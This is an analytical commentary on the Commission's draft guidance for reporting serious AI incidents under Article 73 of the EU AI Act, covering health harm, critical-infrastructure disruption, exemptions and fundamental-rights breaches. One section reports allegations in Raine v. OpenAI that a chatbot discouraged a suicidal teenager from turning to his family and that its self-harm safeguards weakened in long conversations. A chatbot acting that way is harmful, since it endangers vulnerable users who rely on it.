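| Life-threatening illness or injury | A man with chest pain goes into cardiac arrest before the ambulance arrives, but paramedics revive him |
| Temporary or permanent impairment of a body structure or function | A woman having a stroke loses the use of one arm for a month |
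| A condition that requires a hospital stay or prolongs one | A child with asthma, whom paramedics could have treated at home, spends two nights in hospital |
| Medical or surgical intervention to prevent a life-threatening condition or an impairment | A surgeon operates on a wound to save the movement of a hand |
| Chronic disease or serious psychological disease | A caller trapped in a burning house develops post-traumatic stress disorder and cannot work |
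| Foetal distress, foetal death, congenital abnormality or birth defect | A woman in labour waits too long, and the foetus runs short of oxygen |

The threshold is lower than the word "serious" suggests. The Commission sets no minimum length for a temporary impairment, so its list of serious harms could include a passenger who limps for a week after an AI-controlled lift stops abruptly. Its examples of medical intervention include "professional medical care", which could mean one visit to a family doctor if the visit prevents an impairment. A provider that wants to leave out a sprained knee has to argue that the injury is not "serious", but the list is meant to explain that very word. For physical injuries, a low threshold does have the advantage that a company can find out whether someone went to hospital without having to judge how ill they were.

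The Commission lists foetal death as a form of serious harm to health. This implies that the 15-day reporting deadline applies, rather than the ten-day deadline for a death, but the Commission does not say so.

### When a psychological disease counts

Under the Commission's test, a disease is serious when it impairs a person's "significant life activities", which include day-to-day functioning. As worded, the test seems to apply only to psychological disease, so a chronic physical disease appears to qualify however mild it is. Mild eczema would therefore count as serious, while depression would count only if it impaired the person's significant life activities.

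Software that monitors students for cheating during exams, one of the high-risk uses in Annex III, might wrongly flag a student and lead her university to open an investigation. If she is humiliated and sleeps badly for a week, the test does not apply because she has no disease. She would meet it if she developed panic disorder and stopped attending lectures for a term. The case is more difficult if she has the same disorder but forces herself to attend every lecture, because the result then depends on how well she copes, which is a poor guide to how ill she is.

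The wording resembles American disability law, which protects people whose impairment "substantially limits" a major life activity, but the Commission does not include "substantially" or any other measure of degree. It also does not state how long the impairment must last, whether a doctor must have diagnosed the disease, or whether the worsening of an existing illness counts. Worsening should count, because the list includes longer hospital stays for people who are already patients.

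Harm that requires psychiatric treatment in hospital would count as serious under the entry on hospital stays, whatever the diagnosis. The test for psychological disease therefore matters mostly for people who are not hospitalized, whose illness the AI system's provider is least likely to hear about.

### Where the list comes from

In a footnote, the Commission describes the list as "inspired by" MDCG 2023-3 Rev. 2, the Medical Device Coordination Group's guidance on reporting incidents with medical devices. The two lists are nearly identical apart from the words on psychological disease. Most of the entries had already appeared in the Medical Device Regulation's definition of a "serious adverse event", which applies to clinical investigations, in which manufacturers test devices on people. That definition covers only permanent impairments, whereas the MDCG guidance also covers temporary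 ones.

The treatment of mental harm has changed more than once. The Medical Device Coordination Group's first version of the guidance, from February 2023, included bodily impairments "leading to diagnosed psychological trauma". This would have covered a patient who was disfigured by a faulty device and traumatised as a result. The group removed those words in the first revision (Boldrick and Pugh, *MDCG Vigilance Guidance Updated to Include IVDs*, 2024). The second revision does not seem to have restored them. Kemp, writing in a diagnostics industry newsletter, mentions only editorial changes, and the summary of the list in OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2023-3* (2026) has no entry for psychological harm.

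The Commission therefore seems to have borrowed a list whose only mention of psychological trauma had recently been removed, and added a broader entry that does not require physical injury. This suits the AI Act, since software for exams or recruitment rarely causes physical injury.

| | Device guidance, February 2023 | Device guidance, later revisions | Draft guidance on the AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
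| Psychological harm | Diagnosed trauma that follows from a bodily impairment | No entry | Disease that impairs significant life activities |
| Serious harm that nearly happened | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
| Threats to public health | A separate category | A separate category | No equivalent in limb (a) |

Because of the difference in the second row, the two regimes apply the same list differently. A device manufacturer must consider what could have happened in less fortunate circumstances, for example if no one had intervened or the patient had been more vulnerable. If it cannot rule out a listed harm, it must report. Under the AI Act, the provider considers only the harm that occurred, so the exact boundaries of each entry matter more.

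The category of public health threats has no counterpart in limb (a) either. The Medical Device Coordination Group's examples include a cyberattack on life-supporting devices, which a manufacturer would have to report within two days even if it had not yet hurt any patients.

### Recruitment, policing and education

The device guidance assumes that indirect harm to health happens through a medical decision. Casus Consulting (2024) reproduces an example from the first revision, in which a blood-pressure monitor gives inaccurate readings, so the user takes the wrong dose of a drug and their health seriously deteriorates. Outside medicine, there are usually more steps between the error and the harm. For example, a recruitment tool might wrongly reject an applicant, who stays unemployed, falls behind on rent and develops depression six months later. Paragraph 15 does not exclude that depression,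 but the provider will probably never learn of it.

Medical device manufacturers hear about harm from doctors, patients and registries. The Medical Device Coordination Group expects them to consider medical plausibility and the opinion of healthcare professionals when they assess whether a device caused the harm. A company that sells recruitment software has no doctors among its users, and rejected applicants often do not know which product assessed them. The employer knows, but it has little reason to follow the health of people it did not hire, and data protection law would make that hard.

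Correct decisions in these fields can also make people ill. An applicant whom the tool rightly ranks last doesn't get the job either, and may become just as depressed as one ranked last by mistake. An error by the tool therefore causes an applicant's depression only if a properly working tool would not have rejected them.

The list works better for physical injuries. Suppose facial recognition software wrongly matches a man to a suspect, and he breaks his wrist when police arrest him. A broken wrist is an impairment of a body structure, and he would not have been arrested without the match. The provider may still learn little about the injury, because Article 26(5) exempts police forces' sensitive operational data from the deployer's duty to inform.

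Paragraph 15 contains no example of an AI system harming anyone. The Commission could make it much more useful by adding two or three examples from the fields listed in Annex III, including one in which the harm is purely psychological.

### Scale, scope and monetary value

The Commission writes in another footnote to paragraph 15 that an assessment of whether harm is "serious" should "generally" take into account the harm's scale, scope and monetary value. These factors seem hard to apply to an injury to one person, such as a broken hip.

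If "scale and scope" means the number of people harmed, the footnote conflicts with Article 3(49), which refers to "a person's health" in the singular, so one serious injury is enough. Minor harms to different people also do not add up to a serious one under this wording, since 5,000 mild headaches are not serious harm to any one person's health. The device rules avoid this problem by separating harm to an individual from harm to public health. A serious deterioration in health can involve a single patient, while the Medical Device Coordination Group expects a serious public health threat to involve more than an isolated case.

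"Scale and scope" could instead refer to the extent of one person's injuries, so that a burn over half the body would be more serious than a burnt fingertip. This reading is sensible but adds little to the list.

Monetary value is harder to defend as a measure of harm to health. The closest measure of an injury's monetary value is the cost of treatment or the person's lost earnings. A hip operation costs more in Luxembourg than in Bulgaria, and a working surgeon who breaks a hip loses more earnings than a pensioner does. A provider that followed the footnote literally could therefore treat the same injury as serious in one case and minor in another, which nothing in the Act supports.

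Most likely, the Commission meant the footnote to cover every part of the definition and put it where it first explains "serious". In the final guidance, it should apply monetary value only to harm to property and the environment.

### What respondents said

In its questionnaire, the European Commission asked whether respondents agreed with the examples in the health list and whether more were necessary. Those who disagreed had 500 characters to explain why. Neither question mentioned the footnote on scale and monetary value.

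There is little public evidence of the answers. AFME responded only to selected questions and skipped any between the one on incidents and malfunctions and one on infrastructure. No medical-device maker, patient group or consumer organisation appears to have published a view on limb (a). Device makers have less at stake than patients and consumers, because they report harm to health under medical-device rules. Patients and consumers have a particular stake in the test for psychological disease, which is the Commission's main addition to the list.

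### A death after months of chatbot use

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, in San Francisco that August. In their complaint, *Raine v. OpenAI*, they allege that he began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and later confided in it about suicide. They also allege that the chatbot discouraged him from turning to his family, and that OpenAI's monitoring flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm but did not end the conversations.

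OpenAI denies causing the death. In its November 2025 answer to the court, the company blamed "misuse" and "unforeseeable use" of the product. It wrote that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had shown signs of risk for years before he used it.

If the same events had happened in the EU, his death would clearly have qualified, because limb (a) includes any death. It would also have been enough if he had survived a suicide attempt and gone to hospital. Depression that kept him from studying or seeing friends in the preceding months would probably have met the psychological test, but reliance on a chatbot is not in itself a disease.

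Causation is harder to establish. On the day the parents sued, OpenAI acknowledged in a statement that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. A safeguard that stops working after many messages would be a malfunction under the Commission's definition. Causation then depends on whether he would have died when and as he did if the safeguards had worked throughout. His earlier history makes that uncertain, and a court might never be able to decide it with confidence. But after a death, a suspected causal link is enough, and the allegations would easily support that suspicion.

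OpenAI's defence that the use was unforeseeable resembles the Commission's limit for user error. It would be a weak argument against reporting, though, because a company that monitors messages for signs of self-harm expects some messages to contain them.

General conversation is not among the high-risk purposes listed in Annex III. The category depends mainly on the purpose the provider intends, so a chatbot is not high-risk just because it helps a teenager with homework or could be used to rank job applicants. OpenAI would therefore owe no report under Article 73, even if the death fits the definition of a serious incident. The separate duty on providers of the most capable models might apply to the model behind the chatbot.

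A chatbot sold to treat depression would usually be a medical device, so its maker would report a patient's suicide under the device rules rather than limb (a). Article 73 could still apply to other products, such as a talking toy that needs an outside safety assessment before sale. If the toy counted as high-risk and a fault in its conversation led to serious psychological harm to a child, the manufacturer would have to report it.

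## When is a disruption of critical infrastructure both serious and irreversible?

Limb (b), on disruptions of critical infrastructure, has the highest threshold in the definition and a two-day reporting deadline. It may produce very few reports. Article 73(9) exempts some providers that already report under other EU laws, and the European Commission interprets the exemption broadly enough to cover every high-risk AI safety system in power, gas and water supply.

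### What counts as critical infrastructure

Article 3(62) takes its definition of critical infrastructure from the Critical Entities Resilience Directive (CER), a 2022 law meant to keep essential services running through natural disasters, sabotage and other disruptions. The term covers any asset, facility, equipment, network or system, or part of one, that is "necessary for the provision of an essential service". A service is essential if it is crucial for vital functions of society, economic activity, public health and safety, or the environment.

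The law that CER replaced covered only energy and transport, according to *The Incoherency Risk in the EU's New Cyber Security Policies* (2024). CER adds banking, financial markets, health care, water, food, public administration, space and the core of the internet. Member states decide, with some leeway, which organisations in these sectors are "critical entities". The definition in Article 3(62) does not depend on that decision. A small waterworks that a government leaves off its list is still critical infrastructure if the town cannot get water without it.

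The list of infrastructure uses that make an AI system high-risk is much shorter. Point 2 of Annex III covers only safety components in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. It doesn't cover hospitals or food distributors, but a disruption at either can fall under limb (b) if another kind of high-risk system causes it.

Under recital 55 of the Act, a safety component directly protects the infrastructure, or people and property, but is not necessary for the infrastructure to function. The recital's examples include systems that monitor water pressure. Software that decides how much power each plant generates is harder to classify, because a grid cannot run without that decision. In its *Stellungnahme Durchführungsgesetz KI Verordnung*, a comment on Germany's implementing law, the German energy and water association BDEW called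 the definition of a safety component too unspecific. It wanted the definition to distinguish direct from indirect safety functions and to include thresholds of significance. The 2026 amendment changed the definition, so part of this criticism may be out of date.

### When a disruption is serious

In paragraph 19 of its draft guidance, the Commission gives three examples of a serious disruption, and any one of them is enough:

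- The disruption might result in an imminent threat to someone's life or physical safety, including through serious harm to basic supplies or to the core function of the state.
- It involves the destruction of key infrastructure.
- It disrupts social and economic activities.

The Commission cites the CER Directive and recital 55 as guidance, but its example about threats to life closely follows recital 33, which explains when police may use live facial recognition. In the recital, the disruption "would result" in an imminent threat. The Commission weakens this to "might result", so a disruption can qualify even if it harms nobody, but it must have happened.

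The example about social and economic activities sets almost no threshold. Recital 55 refers to "appreciable disruptions in the ordinary conduct of social and economic activities", but the Commission's example leaves out "appreciable". If the traffic lights at one junction fail for ten minutes and deliveries arrive late, economic activity has been disrupted in some sense. Read literally, the example would make nearly every outage serious, so whether an outage met the definition would depend entirely on whether it was also irreversible.

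### When a disruption is irreversible

Paragraph 21 lists five aspects that providers should consider. The clearest is the loss or corruption of essential records, such as patient data or civil registries, that nobody can reliably restore. Another is the permanent loss of a critical node, such as a rail junction, a power substation or a landing station (where undersea cables come ashore), if repair or replacement has "years-long lead times". The Commission treats the loss of a satellite similarly. The others are damage that requires rebuilding or destroys specialised equipment "not readily available", and contamination of water, soil or air, which overlaps with limb (d).

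Only the loss of the records is irreversible in the ordinary sense, since a region that gets a new substation after three years has reversed the disruption. The Commission's looser reading is still better, because engineers can eventually rebuild almost anything, and a literal reading would leave this part of the definition covering little except lost data.

The looser reading needs a time limit, but the Commission gives one only for nodes and satellites. The International Energy Agency reported in 2025 that a large power transformer can take up to four years to obtain, so the loss of one would easily qualify. A pump that takes four months to replace is not "readily available", but four months is far short of "years-long". The entry on rebuilding has no time limit, so it could cover a pumping-station wall that takes a week to replace.

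It is also unclear whether the disruption itself has to be irreversible, or only the physical damage that causes it. On the night of 20 March 2025, a fire at the North Hyde substation in west London destroyed a transformer, and Heathrow Airport closed for most of the next day. Flights resumed that evening, after engineers had switched the airport to other supply points.

If an AI system had caused a fire like that in the EU, the provider could point out that Article 3(49) requires an irreversible "disruption", not irreversible damage. An authority could reply that part of a network counts as critical infrastructure, so the disruption was to the operation of the substation itself. The Commission probably intends the second reading. Engineers design transmission grids to keep working when any single component fails, so the loss of a substation would rarely qualify if customers also had to lose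 service for years.

### Reporting when the damage is still unclear

Two days is often too short to find out whether equipment can be repaired or a backup is intact. In paragraph 22, the Commission therefore says that a provider should submit an initial report if it does not yet know whether the incident is irreversible.

This makes it harder for a provider to argue that it was not "aware" of an incident until an engineer confirmed weeks later that the damage was permanent. The argument arises because the two days start when the provider becomes aware of the incident, and a reversible disruption is not a serious incident under limb (b). It might still have some success in court, because guidance cannot create a duty to report events that turn out not to be serious incidents.

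Paragraph 22 covers only doubts about irreversibility. A provider may also be unsure whether its software caused the outage, and the Commission does not explain how far the "reasonable likelihood" standard in Article 73(2) applies to the two-day deadline. It also does not explain how a provider can withdraw an initial report once technicians have recovered the data.

### Three real outages

AI did not cause any of the following outages, but they show what limb (b) would cover if a high-risk AI system had been responsible.

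At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost almost all their electricity. Trains stopped, traffic lights went dark and mobile networks failed. An expert panel of Europe's grid operators found that excessive voltages had spread through the system and disconnected one generator after another. Portugal's operator restored its transmission grid shortly after midnight, and Spain's operator restored its grid at about 04:00.

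Suppose an AI protection system had wrongly disconnected the first generators. The disruption was serious, since it threatened lives and cut off basic supplies to tens of millions of people. But the operators restarted the grid in less than 16 hours with equipment they already had, so nothing in paragraph 21 applies. Europe's most severe blackout in more than twenty years would therefore fall outside limb (b). The provider would not need to file an initial report either, because power had been back for more than a day when the two-day deadline passed.

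Limb (a) would cover some of the consequences. Spanish media linked several deaths to the blackout, including those of three members of a family in Galicia who died of carbon monoxide poisoning, apparently from a generator. If an AI fault had caused the blackout, it would be an indirect cause of such deaths under the Commission's "but for" test, and the provider would have ten days to report them unless an exception applied.

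On 19 July 2024 the American security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update to its Falcon software, and the Windows computers that installed it crashed and could not restart normally. Microsoft estimated that the update affected 8.5 million devices. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed operations. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but technicians had to repair many of the machines by hand. By CrowdStrike's count, about 99% were back online ten days after the update.

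That outage was also serious but reversible for almost everyone. The remedy was to delete one file, and CrowdStrike published instructions the same day. A few victims might still have met limb (b)'s test because they lost records. Repairing an encrypted disk often required a recovery key, so a hospital that had lost its keys and had no backup could have lost patient data permanently. Limb (b) would then cover that loss, but not the rest of the 8.5 million computer crashes.

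A product like Falcon would not normally be high-risk as a safety component anyway, because Recital 55 excludes components "intended to be used solely for cybersecurity purposes".

A fire in September 2025 at a government data centre in Daejeon, South Korea, fits limb (b) much better. It disabled hundreds of public services. Officials restored most of them over the following weeks and months, but the fire also destroyed a storage system with about 858 terabytes of civil servants' files and no external backup. If those files counted as "essential records", their loss would be irreversible. Recital 55 names fire alarm controls in cloud computing centres as a possible safety component, so an AI system could well play a part in such a fire.

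The irreversibility threshold does not fit the Commission's aim of early warning very well. If an AI system protecting the grid had blacked out Spain and Portugal, a French grid operator using the same software would have needed to know within hours, even if the Spanish grid recovered quickly. The best defence of the high threshold is that energy and cybersecurity authorities would hear about the blackout under other laws. The exceptions in Article 73 rest on a similar assumption.

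### The exceptions in Article 73(9) and (10)

Under the exceptions for providers with equivalent reporting duties (Article 73(9)) and for medical devices (Article 73(10)), only incidents under limb (c) must be reported, not those under limbs (a), (b) or (d).

| High-risk AI system | Limbs reportable under Article 73 |
|---|---|
| Annex III system, provider without an equivalent reporting duty | All four |
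| Annex III system, provider with an equivalent reporting duty | (c) only |
| Medical device or its safety component | (c) only |
| Other product under Section A of Annex I, such as a lift or toy | All four, possibly in addition to a report under product law |
| Product under Section B of Annex I, such as a car or aircraft | None |

In its draft, the Commission treats three laws as equivalent: CER, the cybersecurity directive NIS2 and the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which covers computer failures in the financial sector. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) lists these three, along with the rules on medical devices, as exceptions to full reporting. The laws differ a good deal from Article 73 and from each other.

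| Law | Who reports | What they report | First deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, limb (b) | Provider of the AI system | Serious and irreversible disruption | 2 days |
| CER | Critical entity | Incidents that significantly disrupt an essential service, or could do so | 24 hours |
| NIS2 | Essential or important entity | Significant incidents, including some that could have caused severe disruption | 24 hours |
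| DORA | Financial entity | Major computer-related incidents | At most 24 hours |
| Medical Device Regulation | Manufacturer | Serious incidents, including some that could have harmed someone | 2, 10 or 15 days |

CER and NIS2 are stricter than the AI Act in several ways. Neither requires a disruption to be irreversible, so both could cover the Iberian blackout. Article 23(3) of NIS2 also includes incidents that are "capable of causing" severe disruption. *From Cyber Security Incident Management to Cyber Security Crisis Management* (2025) warns that this wording makes it hard to separate actual significant incidents from possible ones.

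NIS2 defines an incident as an event that compromises data, or services that run on network and information systems. If an AI system sends a valve the wrong instruction while every computer works normally, it is doubtful whether anything has been "compromised" in that sense. CER covers disruptions from any cause, so it would cover this one, but only if the government has designated the operator as a critical entity.

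The reports also go to different authorities. NIS2 reports go to the national computer security incident response team (CSIRT) or another competent authority. Article 23(10), which *Complying with Cybersecurity Legislation* (2026) reproduces, requires the recipient to pass reports from critical entities to the CER authorities. The article does not mention the market surveillance authorities that enforce the AI Act. A grid operator's report could therefore reach two authorities but not the market surveillance authority responsible for the software.

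Article 73(10) applies to medical devices without a test of equivalence. The device rules cover harm to patients, users and public health. If diagnostic software permanently corrupted a hospital's records without hurting a patient, the manufacturer might not have to report it under either law, though the hospital might have to under NIS2. *Cybersecurity of AI medical devices* (2023), written when the AI Act was still a proposal, questioned whether reporting under the device rules was equivalent to reporting under NIS2, partly because, in the Medical Device Coordination Group's view, a security breach such as unauthorised access can occur without harming safety.

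### Whose duty must be equivalent?

Article 73(9) is worded more narrowly than the Commission's summary of it. The Act limits reporting for systems from "providers that are subject to" laws with equivalent duties, whereas the Commission refers in paragraph 56 to AI systems that are subject to those laws. CER, NIS2 and DORA impose their reporting duties on organisations, so strictly speaking no AI system is subject to them.

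The difference matters whenever one company makes the software and another runs the infrastructure. Suppose a French firm sells an AI protection system to a Slovak grid operator. The system fails to disconnect an overloaded line, and the overload destroys three large transformers, which take three years to replace. The grid operator, if it is a critical entity, must notify its CER authority within 24 hours. The French firm does not supply electricity and is not a critical entity, so on the Act's wording it is not exempt and must report to the Slovak market surveillance authority within two days.

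On the Commission's reading, the provider of an AI system in a sector listed in point 2 of Annex III must report a failure only if it also infringed fundamental rights, because those sectors fall under CER (paragraph 57). Paragraph 60 repeats this for NIS2. The Commission's examples of reportable failures are AI systems that discriminate when they cut power or schedule pipe repairs.

The grid operator might still tell the authority about the destroyed transformers, because Article 73(9) does not limit the deployer's duty to inform under Article 26(5). But the provider's duty to investigate under Article 73(6) begins "following the reporting of a serious incident", so it may never begin without a report. Article 20(2) could still require the French firm to investigate, but only if the firm concludes that its system presents a risk.

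In paragraph 57, the Commission also wrongly includes digital infrastructure and banks among the sectors with CER reporting duties. Article 8 of CER exempts both from the chapter that contains those duties, and their incidents come under NIS2 and DORA instead. The mistake may make little practical difference for banks and data centres, but it weakens the claim that CER reporting is equivalent across all the sectors in point 2.

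In the sectors where CER reporting does apply, it should at least start a few months before the high-risk rules for Annex III systems take effect. Member states had until 17 July 2026 to identify critical entities, whose duties start ten months after they receive notice, which should be around the middle of 2027.

### The contradiction in the draft

Earlier in the same draft, the Commission seems to expect reports of the events that paragraphs 57 and 60 exclude. Under paragraph 17, a severe disruption that a provider has reported under NIS2 should also count as a serious incident under the AI Act if it is irreversible and an AI system caused it. Paragraph 18 applies the same rule when the provider learns that another company has reported such a disruption under NIS2 and that the provider's own AI system caused it.

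The two passages are formally compatible, because an event can meet the definition of a serious incident even if nobody has to report it under Article 73. Paragraphs 17 and 18 could be about the definition, and the later ones about the duty to report. This reading fits paragraph 17 reasonably well, because the provider there is itself subject to NIS2 and is therefore the kind of company that Article 73(9) exempts.

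It doesn't fit paragraph 18 well. The Commission describes a provider that finds out about someone else's NIS2 report, which suggests that the NIS2 duty belonged to the customer. The French firm is in that position. The Commission would have little reason to explain when such a provider should recognise a serious incident, and to ask for an initial report within two days in paragraph 22, if the provider never had to report one.

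NIS2 covers some sectors outside point 2 of Annex III, such as food and waste management, so paragraph 18 could still apply there. But limb (b) would then have the least effect on the infrastructure uses that the Act lists as high-risk, even though that list suggests it should matter most for them. Law firms have mostly read the later paragraphs literally. A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* (2025) reads the draft as leaving only rights violations reportable in the CER sectors, and Latham & Watkins read it the same way for NIS2.

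### What is left of limb (b)

Even on the Commission's reading, some high-risk systems can cause a reportable incident under limb (b). Article 73(9) concerns only Annex III, so it does not apply to products covered by Annex I, where Section A includes a law on pressure equipment. If an AI safety component failed to stop a pressure vessel from exploding at a gas storage site, and the explosion destroyed a compressor that took two years to replace, the component's provider would have to report the incident.

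Annex III systems outside point 2 can also cause a qualifying disruption, though usually less directly. For example, software that allocates tasks to workers based on their behaviour is high-risk under the employment heading. If it left a water treatment plant without a trained operator overnight and the pumps burned out as a result, the software's provider would have to report the damage. The provider of an AI system that monitors water pressure would not have to report the same damage if that system had caused it. The Act does not explain why it exempts the more direct cause.

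As Article 73(9) is worded, limb (b) applies in many more cases, because many suppliers of infrastructure software do not run infrastructure themselves. Some are still subject to NIS2, which covers cloud companies and managed service providers. A cloud company that sells an AI system to a waterworks must report failures of its own cloud. It would be hard to argue that this duty is equivalent to a duty to report a flooded pumping station, but the Commission does not discuss the case.

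Restoring the word "providers" to paragraph 56 and rewriting paragraphs 57, 60 and 61 to match would remove most of the contradiction. Software suppliers would then submit more reports, but probably not many more, since the disruption would still have to be irreversible.

### What the consultation asked, and some replies

In its questionnaire, the European Commission asked respondents whether the duties under CER, DORA and NIS2 are "always", "sometimes" or "never" equivalent to Article 73, a question its draft treats as settled. It also asked about the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of digital products. The Cyber Resilience Act places reporting duties on manufacturers, so it could bind the French firm directly, but those duties concern security problems, not ordinary malfunctions.

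AFME answered "always" for DORA, the GDPR and the Cyber Resilience Act. Apart from breaches of fundamental rights, it could not identify an incident that would need a report under the AI Act and was not covered by those laws. It thought reports of such breaches would duplicate GDPR reports, so it asked the Commission to extend the exemption to breaches of rights that the GDPR covers. The Commission cannot do that in guidance, because Article 73(9) expressly keeps the duty to report incidents under limb (c).

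AFME also noticed that paragraph 61 exempts AI systems for credit scoring and insurance pricing insofar as they "are considered financial entities", although software cannot be a financial entity. AFME proposed exempting systems that count as "ICT systems deployed by financial entities" instead (ICT stands for information and communication technology). That wording makes sense but goes further than the Act, because it would exempt a software supplier whenever its customer is a bank.

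AFME accepted the examples of seriousness and irreversibility for limb (b) and wanted no more examples of irreversibility. Its members have little reason to object to a high threshold, especially if they expect to report computer failures under DORA anyway.

*EU: BSA Calls for Smarter, Streamlined AI Incident Oversight* (2025), a statement from the Business Software Alliance, also urged policymakers to avoid "duplicative, overlapping reporting" under AI and cybersecurity laws. The alliance warned that reporting every "hiccup" would make the system noisy and costly. But it listed incidents that "disrupt critical infrastructure" among the serious harms that deserve a report, without requiring the disruption to be irreversible. Under that description, the Iberian blackout would be reportable if an AI system had caused it, although Article 3(49)(b) would not require a report.

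## Which infringements of fundamental rights count?

Limb (c) covers "the infringement of obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights". Where the exceptions for other EU laws apply, only incidents under this limb must be reported, so for many banks, utilities and makers of medical devices it decides whether Article 73 requires anything of them. The European Commission would limit it to infringements that are both significant and large in scale, although neither condition appears in the Act.

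### Obligations and the rights behind them

The Charter of Fundamental Rights of the European Union contains broad rights, such as data protection (Article 8) and non-discrimination (Article 21). It mainly binds the EU's own institutions, and member states when they implement EU law. A private employer that rejects applicants because they are women normally breaks a more specific rule, and limb (c) covers breaches of such rules.

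The equality directives are the clearest examples. Directive 2006/54/EC prohibits sex discrimination in employment, including recruitment. The Racial Equality Directive of 2000 prohibits discrimination based on racial or ethnic origin at work, in education, in social protection and in the supply of goods and services. Another directive from the same year prohibits discrimination based on religion, disability, age or sexual orientation, but only in employment.

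Breaches of data protection law also count. The GDPR requires personal data to be accurate and restricts decisions that a machine makes alone. It can apply to discrimination too. In December 2021 the Dutch data protection authority fined the country's tax administration €2.75 million, partly because a model that flagged childcare benefit claims as risky had used the claimants' nationality.

A court would probably count national rules that implement an EU directive, because excluding them would remove most discrimination from limb (c). The argument for excluding them is that directives bind member states, which then pass the national laws that bind employers, so an employer who discriminates infringes only national law. National rules that go further than EU law would be harder to include. France, for example, prohibits discrimination by place of residence, which no EU equality directive does.

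Infringements of the AI Act itself are another uncertain case. One of the Act's stated aims is to protect fundamental rights, and Article 26(11) requires deployers to tell people when an Annex III system helps to make decisions about them. If a software fault stopped those notices, the deployer would infringe an obligation that seems intended to protect fundamental rights. The Commission does not discuss whether that would be a serious incident.

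Providers also have to make a legal judgement that the other limbs do not require. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) uses limb (c) as an example of a legal threshold that nobody can test in practice. A company would first have to map all the relevant obligations, decide what infringes each one, and then find signs of infringement in its own data. Discrimination law makes this harder, because a rule that puts women at a disadvantage can be lawful if the employer has a good enough justification, which the software company may not know.

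### How the Commission narrows the limb

In paragraph 24 of its draft guidance, the European Commission acknowledges that limb (c) lacks the word "serious", but still wants "intended to protect fundamental rights" read narrowly because Article 73 applies only to serious incidents. Paragraph 26 limits reporting to infringements that "significantly interfere with Charter-protected rights on a large scale".

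The reason, in paragraph 25, is filtering. Without a threshold, authorities could receive reports of incidents that need no action or attention from them.

The argument has a gap, because a narrow reading of "intended to protect fundamental rights" could not determine how many people an infringement must affect. Those words describe the obligations, so reading them narrowly would shorten the list of relevant laws, and might leave out rules on energy markets, for instance.

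Paragraph 26 gives examples from recruitment, credit scoring and biometric identification. Later paragraphs add examples from utilities and finance, where the Commission expects limb (c) to be the only relevant limb. The Commission does not name the obligation that each system infringes, but in most cases one is easy to find.

| The Commission's example | An obligation that could apply |
|---|---|
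| A recruitment system excludes candidates by ethnicity or gender | The equality directives on employment |
| A credit system excludes people with names from a certain region, or from certain neighbourhoods | The Racial Equality Directive, if the rule disadvantages an ethnic group |
| A biometric system frequently misidentifies people of different ethnic backgrounds | Data protection law, which requires accurate data |
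| A system cuts power to poor areas by using a proxy for household income | Doubtful |
| A system ranks pipe replacements with a variable that correlates with ethnicity, which delays access to safe water | The Racial Equality Directive |
| A model uses postcodes and rejects loan applicants from mostly minority neighbourhoods | The Racial Equality Directive |
| A tool infers genetic predispositions from pharmacy purchases and raises premiums | The GDPR's restrictions on health and genetic data |

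The power-cut example is the weakest. Article 21 of the Charter mentions "property" as a ground of discrimination, but the equality directives do not cover income. EU electricity law forbids distribution companies from discriminating between grid users, but it is debatable whether that rule is meant to protect fundamental rights or to keep the market fair. The case would be much stronger if most residents of the poor areas also belonged to an ethnic minority.

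The pipe example has a close precedent. A Bulgarian electricity company had fixed its meters six to seven metres up in a mainly Roma district but at an accessible height elsewhere. In 2015 the Court of Justice held that the Racial Equality Directive applied to the practice. The complainant was a shopkeeper who was not Roma but suffered the same disadvantage as her neighbours.

### Does the Act support the narrowing?

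Some threshold is sensible. The GDPR contains many small duties, such as answering a person's request for their data within a month. If a fault in a recruitment tool delayed one answer by a day, the plain wording of limb (c) would make the delay a serious incident, and the provider would have to report it to the authority and investigate. Legislators are unlikely to have wanted this. The Court of Justice reads provisions in light of their context and purpose, so it could rely on the word "serious" in the defined term, "serious incident", to exclude minor breaches from limb (c).

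The Act's text suggests that an infringement need not be serious to count. Legislators put "serious" in every other part of the definition but left it out of this one, and guidance cannot add it. AFME, which represents the financial industry, disagreed with the Commission's examples partly because the missing word "creates ambiguity". It also pointed out that paragraph 26 requires a large scale, while other passages seem to include single incidents.

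Paragraph 13 is the obvious case. The Commission's examples of indirect causation there include a credit system that wrongly flags one person as unreliable, after which a lender refuses the loan. A refused loan does not injure anyone, disrupt infrastructure or damage property, so it could only fall under limb (c). Under paragraph 26, however, one refused loan could never be one of the "serious harms" in Article 3(49). The conflict remains even if paragraph 13 is only about causation, because the Commission introduces the example as an illustration of how an incident can cause those harms.

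Even if "serious" is implied, that does not mean the infringement must affect many people. One death is enough for limb (a), so the term "serious incident" does not itself require scale. In a footnote on the meaning of "serious", the Commission lists scale as a factor to consider, but in paragraph 26 it makes scale a condition.

That condition excludes some of the gravest infringements. In January 2020 police in Detroit arrested Robert Williams after facial recognition software wrongly matched him to a shoplifter, and held him for about 30 hours. A similar arrest by a European police force would interfere significantly with one man's rights, but not on a large scale. The EU's agency for fundamental rights (FRA, 2025) singles out decisions on public benefits and asylum as areas where AI can profoundly affect rights, and a wrong asylum decision can send one person back to persecution.

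*Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) argues that the Act treats some impacts as unacceptable whatever their probability. If regulators only multiplied severity by probability, they would rate a very severe but very unlikely impact as a mild risk. By the same logic, a very severe infringement should still count even if it affected only one person.

The Commission could solve most of this problem by requiring either condition instead of both, so that an infringement is reportable if it is grave for one person or affects many people.

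| Case, assuming a breach of EU law | Plain wording | Significant and large in scale | Significant or large in scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer to a data request arrives a day late | Yes | No | No |
| One wrongful arrest after a false match | Yes | No | Yes |
| One loan refused because of a false flag | Yes | No | Depends on the effect on the applicant |
| A hiring tool rejects thousands of women unlawfully | Yes | Yes | Yes |

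This version would still add words to the Act, and a court might reject it too. But it would exclude trivial breaches, which is the Commission's stated aim, while still covering the arrest.

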